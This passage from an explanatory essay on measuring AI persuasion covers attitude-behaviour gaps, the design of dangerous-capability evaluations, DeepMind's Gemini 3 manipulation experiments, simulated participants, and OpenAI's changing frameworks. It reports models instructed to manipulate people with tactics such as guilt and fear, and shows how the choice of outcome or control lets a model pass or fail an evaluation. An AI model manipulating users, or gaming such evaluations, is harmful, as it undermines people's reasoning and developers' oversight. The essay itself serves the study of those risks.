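A measure can be reliable for one comparison and unreliable for another. *The reliability paradox* describes this in cognitive tests, where a task that consistently produces an effect in a group can still be poor at telling its members apart. An attitude scale may have the opposite problem. It can easily separate supporters of a road toll from opponents, yet be unreliable for comparing eight chatbot strategies whose effects differ by a point or two.

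Noise also shrinks effects expressed in standard deviation units, because random variation in answers widens the spread that researchers divide by. The observed effect equals the true effect multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability for distinguishing people. A true effect of 0.40 would appear as 0.38 on a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.9, and as 0.28 on a single question with a reliability of 0.5. Two measures of the same opinion can therefore show different effect sizes even if their averages move by the same number of points.

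The attenuation formula works only if the errors in the two sets of effects are unrelated. They are usually related in AI experiments, because the same participants supply both outcomes. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, studied this problem with Netflix's product tests in mind. They show that the covariance of the estimated effects (the unstandardised form of a correlation) is the covariance of the true effects plus a term for the shared errors. Running more experiments of the same size does not remove the second term. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) starts from the same split, which medical statisticians also use when they test whether a quick measurement can stand in for a slow one. For correlations it becomes:

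observed = true × √(*R*ₓ*R*ᵧ) + error correlation × √((1 − *R*ₓ)(1 − *R*ᵧ))

Here *R*ₓ and *R*ᵧ are the two reliabilities. If the errors correlate at 0.44, the person-level figure for the control group in the invented toll experiment, the second term raises the observed correlation by 0.26, from 0.31 to 0.57.

Shared errors therefore make it harder to attribute the near-zero correlations in the petition experiments to noise. The March 2026 experiment also estimated effects fairly reliably. It had about 1,000 people per strategy, so if changes in support varied no more widely than support itself, the standard error of each strategy's effect was at most about 0.03 standard deviations. The effects ranged from 0.02 to 0.25, so more than 70% of the variation between strategies was probably real, compared with about 69% for signing. With those reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.84, the value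 implied by O'Keefe's review of older persuasion research, would appear as roughly 0.58, but the observed correlation was 0.18. Chance in which eight strategies were tested could still explain the remaining gap, but noise in the individual effects could not. Noise also doesn't explain why facts about the issue did better on attitudes than on signatures.

Researchers can avoid the shared errors by measuring attitudes and signatures in separate groups. Bibaut and colleagues offer a statistical alternative for existing data. Their method pairs each person's result on one outcome with the effect on the other outcome, estimated from everyone else in the same experiment, so one person's quirks can't affect both figures in a pair.

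### Mismatched targets

An attitude question and an action may concern different things. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) described attitudes and actions by four elements: the action, its target, the context and the time. They reviewed the research and found strong relationships only where at least the target and the action matched. This is the compatibility principle. For example, if the behaviour is signing a petition for a road toll, "Do you support a road toll?" specifies a target but no action, while "Are you in favour of signing this petition for the toll today, with your name and email address?" matches the behaviour on all four elements.

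This makes LaPiere's results less puzzling. His letter asked hotels and restaurants about "members of the Chinese race" in general, whereas the staff had met two particular people with an American professor. Whoever answered the letter also may not have been the person at the desk. Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that the study is commonly misread as showing a conflict between attitudes and behaviour. In their view, LaPiere regarded an attitude as a tendency to act and was warning that a questionnaire may fail to measure it.

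Kraus's meta-analysis supports the principle, since attitudes and behaviour correlated more strongly in studies where both were equally specific. The evidence is less complete than the principle's textbook status suggests. *Progress on theory of planned behavior research*, a review of the leading theory of how attitudes and intentions lead to action, reports that individual studies find stronger relationships when measures are well matched. It also describes matching as a prominent moderator that syntheses of research on the theory have not yet tested.

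In the petition experiments, the attitude and behaviour measures shared a target but involved different actions. In the conspiracy experiments, the contexts differed, because a probability rating is private and a social media post is public. Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, expect attitudes to predict behaviour poorly when people report them in private and act in public, or the reverse.

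A mismatch between the attitude questions and the act of signing could lower the correlation across strategies. But it would explain why facts about the issue came last for signatures only if the facts improved people's opinion of the cause while the other strategies improved their opinion of signing. In that case, a question about signing would have ranked the strategies in much the same order as the signatures did. The published comparisons can't test this because they measured attitudes only toward the petition and the sponsor.

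A question that closely matches the behaviour can also be a poor measure of opinion change. Someone who says they are in favour of signing this petition today has nearly stated an intention to sign it. Their answer may predict the signature very well, but it reveals little about whether the chatbot changed their view of tolls. The principle also concerns individuals, so a question can predict who will sign and still rank the chatbots in the wrong order, as the toll example showed.

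### Thresholds for action

In the 1960s, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that many gaps between attitudes and actions are illusions, because researchers forget that some ways of expressing an attitude are harder than others. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, develop this idea with examples from environmental protection. Almost anyone can say in a survey that they worry about the climate. Recycling takes a little more effort, cycling to work takes more, and living without a car is harder still. People with stronger attitudes take harder actions, and in the ideal case anyone who takes a hard action also takes all the easier ones.

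On this view, LaPiere's hotels were consistent. Refusing a couple at the desk is more awkward than refusing a hypothetical guest by letter, so a mildly prejudiced manager would refuse only by letter. A hotel would have been inconsistent if it had turned the couple away and then written that Chinese guests were welcome.

The simplest version assumes that people act only if their attitude reaches a threshold. Suppose attitudes to the toll follow a normal distribution, and people sign a petition only if their attitude is at least 1.0 standard deviation above the original average.

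| What the chatbot does | Threshold, measured from the new average | Share who sign |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 15.9% |
| Raises everyone's attitude by 0.2 | 0.8 | 21.2% |
| Lowers the threshold by 0.6 | 0.4 | 34.5% |

The chatbot in the last row raises the signing rate by 18.6 percentage points without changing anyone's attitude, perhaps by helping people plan when to sign or by making the form seem less trouble. An attitude scale would show no effect for this chatbot. The chatbot in the middle row would show a larger effect on the scale but raise the signing rate by only 5.3 points.

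The same change in attitudes can also look large or small depending on how difficult the measured action is. If attitudes are normally distributed and everyone's rises by 0.2 standard deviations, the share of people taking an easy action could rise from 50% to 57.9%, while the share taking a harder one rises only from 2.3% to 3.6%. This may be one reason the same conversations had a large effect on signatures and a small one on donations and clicks.

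If each strategy moves everyone equally and doesn't change the threshold, the rankings for attitudes and signing must agree. They can differ when strategies move different people. Suppose one chatbot raises attitudes by 0.4 for everyone below the average. The average rises by 0.2, but nobody new reaches the threshold. Another chatbot adds 0.4 only for people between 0.6 and 1.0, which raises the average by less than 0.05 but increases signing from 15.9% to 27.4%. Average attitude therefore ranks the first chatbot higher even though the second produces more signatures, and signing in this example depends only on attitude.

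A lower threshold for signing fits the petition results better than a change in attitudes, whether uniform or uneven. Attitudes moved mainly among non-supporters, while signing rose mainly among supporters. If attitude change had carried the supporters over the threshold, their support should have risen too, and a check by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that the scale's upper limit did not conceal such a rise. With a fixed threshold, an increase in support of 0.15 standard deviations for everyone would add at most 6 percentage points to signing, but signing rose by 19.7 points in March. Some strategies that raised signing also had no significant effect on attitudes.

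The weakness of the theory is that a threshold is easy to invent after the fact. Kaiser and Wilson use a probabilistic version called the Rasch model, in which the logarithm of the odds of acting equals a person's attitude minus the action's cost:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = attitude − cost

Raising attitude by one unit has the same effect as lowering the difficulty of signing by one unit, so a count of signatures can't show which of them changed. Campbell also recognised a risk of circularity, because attitudes inferred from people's actions can't explain those same actions. Kaiser and Wilson reply that researchers can measure the attitude with one set of responses and test it with another.

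Kaiser and Wilson tried this with survey data from the 1984 US presidential election. They combined 44 opinions and feelings about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale into a single scale and used it to predict how people later said they had voted. The chance of classifying a voter correctly rose from 58% to 87%. This is good evidence that attitudes can predict a vote, but it hardly tests the role of difficulty, since marking a ballot for Reagan takes the same effort as marking it for Mondale. Kaiser and Wilson present the election as an illustration and did not expect to find a meaningful order of difficulty in it.

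Kaiser, Kibbe and Hentschke (2021) propose in *Offsetting behavioral costs with personal attitude* that the gap between attitudes and actions may come partly from ignoring the time, money and exertion that actions require. In Wallace and colleagues' meta-analysis, the correlation between attitudes and behavior fell from 0.41 to 0.30 when both social pressure and difficulty were one standard deviation above average. Pressure may weaken the correlation because people who feel pushed will act regardless of what they think. A chatbot that spends seven minutes urging someone to sign also applies pressure.

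Arithmetic could also produce part of such a fall. Even if attitudes alone decided who signs, with everyone above some threshold signing, the person-level correlation between attitude and signing would be 0.80 when half of people sign, 0.66 when 15.9% sign and 0.36 when 2.3% do. Kaiser and Schultz (2009), in *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, describe how this link changes as actions get harder as controversial, and compare three possibilities: it strengthens, weakens or follows a curve. The simple threshold gives a curve, with the strongest link where half of people act.

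### Different causes for opinions and actions

Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes people's minds, from mobilisation, which gets people to act on views they already hold. If the two have different causes, a strategy can be good at one and poor at the other, and there is no reason to expect the strategies that change attitudes most to also produce the most signatures.

In *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome*, Albarracín and Zhou propose that beliefs, attitudes and behaviour respond to different kinds of intervention. Information about what is likely to be true should work best on beliefs. Attitudes should respond to feelings and to information about whether something is good or bad, and behaviour should respond to recommendations, practice and instructions for overcoming obstacles. They class concrete plans for when and how to act as a behavioural strategy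 because a plan gives people a script to follow.

The petition experiments fit this explanation well. Facts were more effective at changing attitudes than at getting people to sign, while planning and commitment were among the best strategies for getting signatures. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect on attitudes across 13 human and AI conditions. The information also reached people who disagreed. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of humans. The AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points for people a quarter of the way up the range of starting attitudes and 3.7 points for those three-quarters of the way up, although people who already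 agree also have less room to move.

Another part of Albarracín and Zhou's theory fits the AI evidence badly. They argue that a well-matched strategy can provoke resistance in people who already hold the opposite view. They cite a meta-analysis in which the odds of people believing a false claim on an unfamiliar subject were about 272 to 1, while the odds of them believing a later correction were only 8 to 1. By that reasoning, facts should be less persuasive to opponents, but in the Levers experiments the largest effects were among people who initially disagreed. Albarracín and Zhou note that many of their comparisons are between separate studies, and they offer their untested predictions as a guide for research.

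Separate causes also leave much of the increase in signatures unexplained. The weakest of the eight strategies, giving facts about the issue, still added about two-thirds as many signatures as the best one, so most of the increase probably came from something all eight shared, such as the chatbot's request to sign.

Information can also affect behaviour. The AI that outperformed the canvassers at raising donations had instructions to explain what individual gifts achieve, and facts about an action's results may mobilise people when facts about the issue do not. But participants' ratings make it hard to say what worked. The AI's lead over the canvassers was largest for help with planning (15.0 points out of 100) and for drawing people into commitments (12.6). It was smaller for information about impact (10.3), which was the only strategy in its instructions.

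This explanation overlaps with the one based on thresholds, since a plan may work by making the action easier. If effort is the obstacle, a shorter form should help as much as a plan. But planning and commitment should still help when signing takes a single click if they motivate people in themselves.

### Answers that don't reflect opinions

A measure can also change because participants are polite, guess what the study is about or copy text. The measured effect is then the real effect on opinion plus a reporting effect, which differs between measures. Copying probably explains much of why writing assistants affected what people wrote more than their survey answers. Politeness may explain why flattering chatbots got good ratings without a detectable effect on opinions.

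If insincere answers were the main problem, responses that take little effort should change more than those that take more. But in the petition experiments, the standardised effect was larger on signing than on stated support. This counts against the simplest form of the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people may also sign out of politeness when a friendly chatbot has just asked them to.

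Self-reports can inflate the agreement between measures as well as reduce it. Kraus found higher correlations between attitudes and behaviour in studies where people reported their own behaviour, perhaps partly because people who have just said they support a cause don't want to admit that they did nothing for it. An AI study that asked participants whether they had signed a petition, without checking, could therefore overstate how well attitudes predict action.

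Even sincere questions about people's attitudes can strengthen the link between those attitudes and behaviour. Glasman and Albarracín pooled 128 experimental conditions in which 4,598 people formed attitudes to unfamiliar things. The attitudes predicted later behaviour better when people had reported them repeatedly, which made them easier to recall, and when people had heard only one side, which made them more stable. Participants in the petition experiments rated their support twice and, unless they were in the control group, heard a one-sided case shortly before they could sign. These conditions should make individuals more likely to act in line with their stated attitudes, although child poverty and nuclear weapons were already familiar subjects. The measures are therefore unlikely to have diverged because participants were asked too few questions about their attitudes.

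Follow-up surveys also help test whether measured opinion change is real. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* argues that effects lasting for months are hard to attribute to inattention or to saying what researchers want to hear. This is reasonable for the small part of AI's effect that remained at the follow-up. The much larger part that had disappeared may have been real changes of mind that faded, or answers that people gave only because the conversation was fresh. A survey months later can't distinguish between these, because both would be gone by then. An apparently unrelated survey the next day would distinguish them better, because most real change should last overnight, while much of the pressure to please a chatbot or a researcher should not.

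### Separating the explanations

The same explanation takes a different form for each measure. The table shows what each would mean in practice.

| Explanation | Attitude scales | Written text | Ratings | Petitions and donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaps of a point or two between strategies get lost | Coding errors add to sampling error | Studies have too few conditions to compare | Yes-or-no outcomes need very large samples |
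| Mismatched targets | The question concerns the issue, not the act | A public post differs from a private belief | The question concerns the message or chatbot | The act involves a form, a name and a sponsor |
| Thresholds | Answering costs almost nothing | Publishing can cost a reputation | Answering costs almost nothing | Less effort means more action, with no change of mind |
| Different causes | Facts about the issue | Suggested topics and phrases | Flattery and warmth | Plans, pledges and direct requests |
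| Reporting | Guesses about the study | Copied sentences | Politeness | Signing to please the chatbot |

Existing data can't distinguish most of these explanations, because researchers have rarely varied the question, the effort and the setting in the same experiment. The next table gives a test for each pair of explanations, except that a single test distinguishes noise from all the others.

| Rival explanations | Experiment | What would separate them |
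|---|---|---|
| Noise or any other | Repeat the same strategies with several times as many people, measuring attitudes and actions in separate groups | With noise, the two rankings converge; otherwise the same reversals return |
| Mismatched targets or thresholds | Ask about the cause or about signing, then show people a short or a long form | With mismatch, the question about signing ranks strategies correctly; with thresholds, the short form gets more signatures from people with the same attitudes |
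| Mismatched targets or different causes | Compare facts with planning, and ask about both the cause and signing | With mismatch, planning improves attitudes to signing; with different causes, it adds signatures without improving either attitude |
| Mismatched targets or reporting | Ask both questions, either straight after the chat or in an unrelated survey the next day | With mismatch, the wording matters more; with reporting, the setting does |
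| Thresholds or different causes | Combine planning or no planning with a one-click or a full-length form | With thresholds, planning adds little to the one-click form; with different causes, it helps about equally with both |
| Thresholds or reporting | Vary the length of the form, and whether people think the chatbot will learn if they signed | With thresholds, length matters; with reporting, signatures fall when the choice is private |
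| Different causes or reporting | Compare facts with planning, and ask about attitudes in an unrelated survey the next day | With different causes, facts keep their lead on attitudes; with reporting, the lead shrinks or disappears |

Testing whether thresholds or different causes explain the disagreement would be the most useful for interpreting the petition results, and it is feasible. The test compares the benefit of planning between the two forms. If a little under half of people sign, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in that benefit requires about 3,100 people in each of the four groups. The total of roughly 12,400 is smaller than the number who took part in the two petition experiments.

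## What dangerous-capability evaluations of persuasion measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, usually before the developer releases it. A developer testing for persuasion has to judge the model while researchers still disagree about why attitudes, ratings and actions give different results. Whether the model passes can depend on which of these the developer measures.

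### Thresholds and rankings

A developer may want to know whether a model's influence exceeds some risk threshold, or whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one. To answer the first question, the developer needs a measure that gets the size of the effect right, but for the second, it is enough that the measure ranks the models correctly.

In an invented example, three models have true effects of 6, 8 and 12 points, and the developer considers anything above 10 too risky.

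| Model | True effect | Result on test X | Result on test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 16 | 7 |
| C | 12 | 24 | 11 |

Test X ranks the models correctly but wrongly flags A and B as too risky. Test Y correctly flags only C but wrongly ranks A above B.

Suppose a test reports *a* + *b*τ for a model whose true effect is τ. The test ranks models correctly for any positive *b*. But if the developer flags models that score above a threshold *T*, it will flag every model whose true effect exceeds (*T* − *a*)/*b*. Test X has *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, so a threshold of 10 flags models with true effects above 5 instead of 10.

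A demand effect that is the same for every model raises every model's measured effect by the same amount, which could push a safe model over the threshold. Fading matters too. In the Levers experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month, so a limit of 10 points straight after a chat would allow a change of about 4 points to remain after a month. If every model's effect fades at the same rate, the ranking of the models stays the same.

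No choice of *a* and *b* can fix a mismatch between outcomes, such as the one between attitudes and signatures in the petition experiments.

A model's risk depends on how many people it reaches as well as how much it influences each one, so even a perfect measurement of its effect per person is not enough to determine the risk. A model that changes the vote of one user in a hundred would change 100,000 votes if 10 million people used it. A risk threshold for a single conversation therefore needs an assumption about how many people will have one.

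### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published the methods and detailed results behind the manipulation tests in Google's Gemini 3 model card. They ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. The 10,101 participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third, the control group, then turned over cards that argued mainly for one side. The others talked with the model for at least five turns while it pursued a hidden goal.

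In half of these conversations, the model had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics ("explicit steering"). In the rest, it had a goal but was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation ("non-explicit steering").

The researchers turned the opinion scale into two yes-or-no outcomes. A belief counted as strengthened if the participant began neutral or on the model's side and moved at least half the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. It counted as flipped if the participant began on the other side and crossed the midpoint. Participants then had two chances to act.

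| Subject | Opinion | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a policy | Agreeing to sign an anonymous petition | Giving part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to divide a sum between a safer and a riskier fund | Asking to speak to a financial adviser | Staking an extra bonus on the chosen division |
| Health | Preference between two supplements | Asking to consult a health adviser | Giving up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

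The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all inventions. The petition also asked less of people than the real ones described earlier.

Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios. In finance, 49% of people under explicit steering strengthened their belief, compared with 17% of those who read the cards. The odds were 316 to 328 under explicit steering and 99 to 489 with the cards, so the odds ratio was 4.76. A ratio of 1 would mean the AI did no better than the cards. The next table gives the results for explicit steering, with 95% intervals.

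| Subject | Belief strengthened | Belief flipped | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The AI had its largest effects on beliefs about investments and its smallest on beliefs about supplements. In health, the version without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards: 50% of people strengthened their belief with the AI, compared with 58% with the cards. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive in health conversations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards on medical topics may be the reason.

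The odds ratios depend on how persuasive the control cards were. Under explicit steering, the share of people who strengthened their belief was 59% in health, 56% in policy and 49% in finance, the reverse of the order by odds ratio. The health cards quoted supposed members of a focus group and were far more persuasive than the finance cards, which gave analysts' views. A developer could therefore raise a model's odds ratio by writing less persuasive cards. This matters less when two models are compared against the same cards, but it makes the ratio a poor basis for a threshold unless everyone agrees on the control.

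### What the petitions and donations counted

Each participant saw a petition that matched their opinion at the end of the experiment, and the donation went to a group that shared that opinion. Someone who resisted the model could therefore sign a petition against its position. Finance and health were similar, since people staked money on their own division of the funds and sought advice about the supplement they preferred.

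Suppose 200 people see the cards and another 200 talk with the AI. The table shows two things the AI could do.

| | People on the AI's side | Signatures for its side | Signatures against | All signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 100 | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| AI that changes minds | 140 | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| AI that makes both sides keener to sign | 100 | 42 | 42 | 84 |

A count of all signatures would show no effect for the AI that won 14 signatures for its cause and reduced the other side's total by 14, but a clear effect for the AI that didn't change the balance between the two sides.

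Akbulut and colleagues also describe the outcome as signing a petition aligned with the model's goal. If they counted only those signatures, the effect on signing would partly repeat the effect on belief, because persuading someone would change which petition they saw. On either reading, the results can't show independently how well belief change predicts action. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem because each participant's petition stayed the same whatever they came to believe.

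The results for India show another gap between beliefs and actions. In policy and health, Indian participants made more commitments of both kinds than people in the UK and US, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference.

This is good evidence that answers differ between countries, but weaker evidence that the AI's influence differs. The comparisons combined people who talked with the AI and people who read the cards. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign and donate regardless of what they had read, just as people in the invented toll experiment differed before they used a chatbot. The policies and the value of the bonuses also varied between countries. To compare influence, researchers would need to calculate the AI's effect relative to the cards within each country, then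 test whether those effects differ.

The study also tested only one model, so it can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than its predecessor. The policy experiments had about 1,190 people in each AI condition. But if 40% of people sign after talking with an old model and 43% with a new one, a study needs about 4,200 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

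### Efficacy and propensity

Efficacy is how much a model changes people's beliefs or actions, and propensity is how often it uses manipulative tactics. In the policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues looked for manipulative cues with the LLM judge described earlier, which was unreliable on borderline replies. The judge flagged at least one cue in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

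Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. In finance and health, where the study did not count cues, explicit steering did significantly better in three of eight comparisons, all of them about beliefs. Some cues were associated with more belief change and others with less, but this doesn't show what the cues caused, because the model may have used guilt or fear when someone was already resisting.

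On policy topics, beliefs strengthened in 56% of people under explicit steering and 55% under non-explicit steering. The margin of error on the difference was about 5 points, so a modest advantage from manipulation could have gone undetected. But manipulative cues appeared more than three times as often under explicit steering, so a developer who counted them would have expected a much larger difference in influence.

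Propensity is attractive to developers because they can measure it without recruiting people to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that if cues strongly predicted influence, counting them could become a practical test before release, but their results give little support for such a test.

Another reason they count cues is that manipulation can wrong someone even when it fails. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's ability to reason, and call the resulting wrong "process harm". "Outcome harm" occurs when the person changes a belief or action to their own detriment. A chatbot that tries to frighten Ruth into supporting the toll commits a process harm even if she ignores it.

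Efficacy has the opposite limitation, because it includes honest persuasion. A test of efficacy could rate a model as dangerous for changing many minds with accurate evidence, even if the model manipulated no one. Developers therefore need to decide whether they are trying to prevent manipulation or persuasion in general before they choose a measure.

Explicit steering also doesn't necessarily show the most a model can do. Someone planning an influence campaign would presumably use whatever worked best, such as facts and evidence, which ranked first in the Levers experiments. That might produce larger effects than telling an AI to use guilt and fear. The DeepMind results are better read as the minimum Gemini 3 Pro could achieve than as the maximum.

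### A pass and a fail for the same model

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs extra safeguards if talking with it at least doubles the odds of an outcome compared with reading the cards. This example uses an invented threshold with real finance results under explicit steering.

| Outcome | After cards | After AI | Odds ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 17% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | Fail |
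| Belief flipped | 35% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | Fail |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 20% | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | Pass |
| Staked the bonus | 52% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | Pass |

Gemini 3 Pro fails on beliefs but passes on behaviour. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the difference, because both belief intervals are entirely above 2 and both behaviour intervals are entirely below it.

The actions measured here are further from the harm than the answers on a scale, even though actions usually require more of people. If the worry is that an AI will talk people into risky investments, a request for a professional adviser could even be reassuring, because the adviser might talk them out of it. People who stake their bonus do put money at risk, but they may be staking it on a cautious division of funds. The division used hypothetical money, but it shows whether people moved towards the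 fund the AI was promoting. The failing verdict therefore seems more informative about this harm.

The choice of outcome also changes which subject looks most worrying. Finance is much higher than policy on strengthened beliefs (4.76 against 1.46) but slightly lower on commitments in principle (1.20 against 1.34). This reversal is much less certain than the change from fail to pass, because the gap in commitments is well within the margin of error and signing a petition isn't comparable to requesting an adviser.

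A cautious developer could fail a model that crosses the threshold on any one outcome, but this makes false alarms more common. If each of four independent outcomes has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 19%. Requiring a model to cross the threshold on every outcome before failing it would have let Gemini 3 Pro pass. Under either rule, the developer should choose the outcomes and the threshold before seeing results. Otherwise, it could pick the outcome that gives the verdict it wants.

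### Simulated participants

A simulated participant is a language model playing the person to be persuaded. It costs far less than a volunteer, and researchers can use it to test tactics that would be unethical to try on people. But Dementaviciute and colleagues found that automated tests with a simulated audience can differ on which model is most persuasive.

Akbulut and colleagues also had Gemini talk with simulated participants about public policy, varying how much the participants knew and how strongly they resisted advice. Under explicit steering, the judge found manipulative cues in 64.5% of responses, compared with 30.3% in the conversations with people. Under non-explicit steering, the rates were 22.3% and 8.8%. Explicit steering produced more cues in both settings, but the simulated rates were more than twice the real ones. A developer with a limit of 20% would have failed the non-explicit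 version based on the simulated conversations but passed it based on the real ones.

Simulations can exaggerate belief change even more. In *From Synthetic to Human*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tried to persuade about 1,200 real Americans to act in more environmentally friendly ways. They repeated the experiment with 1,200 simulated participants based on those people's characteristics and 1,200 "synthetic" ones with computer-generated profiles. Participants in all three groups either read a fixed text or talked with a standard or personalised chatbot. The figures below are from an earlier version of the paper, *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, and have been converted to points out of 100.

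| Change in | Real people | Simulated | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | 1.4 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| Intentions to act | 0.7 | 10.7 | 18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | 1.7 | 13.9 | 24.6 |
| Reported use of single-use plastic | 0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

The language models changed their answers substantially while real people barely changed theirs, which Doudkin and colleagues call the "synthetic persuasion paradox". The last row is especially informative because a single session can't change how much plastic someone has already used. Doudkin and colleagues suggest that the models were giving socially desirable answers.

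Using real people's characteristics reduced the exaggeration on most measures but did not remove it. A developer also couldn't correct the results by dividing them all by the same number, because the simulated change was about 3.5 times the real one for policy support, about eight times for consumption and about 16 times for intentions.

The study is much less informative about whether simulations can rank strategies. It tested four: appeals to morality, appeals to a person's future self, practical suggestions, and a free choice by the chatbot. These strategies had almost no effect on real people, so there was hardly any true order for a simulation to reproduce. For policy support, the final scores of real and synthetic participants correlated at −0.91 across the strategies. But with only four data points, the approximate 95% interval runs from −1.00 to 0.40, so this is weak evidence that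 the simulation ranked the strategies backwards.

Doudkin and colleagues chose these strategies after testing a longer list on 15,000 synthetic participants, and one of the options they dropped was scientific information. The Levers experiments found that facts and evidence worked best on real people, although on political issues. Doudkin and colleagues didn't test the dropped strategy on people, so nobody knows whether it would have worked best, but an early simulated test could mislead a later human one by screening out a strategy that works on people.

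Chen, Chen and Li (August 2026) examined individual judgements in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, using posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change it. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had received no such acknowledgement. Eight models played the poster and decided whether each reply had changed their view.

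The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Cohen's κ, which, like Krippendorff's α, adjusts for agreement expected by chance, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so much of the error would remain after averaging several of them.

The models also made different kinds of mistake. Exactly half of the replies had succeeded, but the published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged about 80% of them successful and GLM-4.7 only about 33%. These results suggest that some models, used as simulated participants, would make a persuader look weaker than it is, so a developer could not assume that a low score rules out danger.

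Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the human labels. A post's author might never have read a reply labelled unsuccessful, or might have changed their mind without saying so. Models that agree poorly with people about individual replies might also still rank types of reply usefully. Replies that combined reasoning, emotion and credibility had the highest success rate with both people and models. But people responded better to new ideas, while the models responded better to replies that used much of the original post's vocabulary. A chatbot optimised to persuade simulated people could learn to repeat their words, and seem to improve without becoming more persuasive to humans.

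Simulated participants are therefore most useful for finding obvious failures and choosing what to test on people. Before using them to rank models, a developer should check that their ranking matches the one from human experiments across a varied set of models. None of these studies justifies using simulated participants to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### How OpenAI's treatment changed

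At the start of 2024, persuasion was one of four risks that OpenAI tracked under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI rated each risk from low to critical. The critical level for persuasion, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, meant convincing almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. An attitude scale alone could not have tested for this, because the definition required an action.

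In April 2025, the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), removed persuasion. It explains that the framework now covers only "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. To qualify for tracking, a risk has to meet five criteria:

- There must be a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
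- Tests must be able to measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- The harm must be severe under a plausible scenario.
- It must be something that people could not already do with existing tools.
- It must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit the criteria, but does not specify which ones it fails. It argues that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as technical standards for showing where content came from. It also points to other protections, including investigations of influence operations and a ban on using its products to manipulate political views. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal, and thezvi also argued against it.

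The exclusion follows fairly naturally from such a high bar for harm, since a campaign that swung a close election might kill nobody and cause no measurable financial damage. The harm could still be large, which is a reason to doubt whether deaths and financial losses capture the harm of political manipulation. The requirement for measurement is a more serious obstacle, because nobody has shown that attitude scales or counts of signatures closely track the chance of severe harm.

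In May 2026, legal obligations led OpenAI to include harmful manipulation in its documents again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its obligations under California law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework lists manipulation as a systemic risk, with examples such as election interference and influence operations. It defines systemic risk to include incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than in the Preparedness Framework.

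The document sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over a model. It sets none for manipulation, where it describes OpenAI's approach as "exploratory". OpenAI reasons that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing a model beforehand.

In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after a model called Astra came close to a critical level of cyber capability. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level, and the company was still using the framework to judge the model.

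### Google, the EU and the UK

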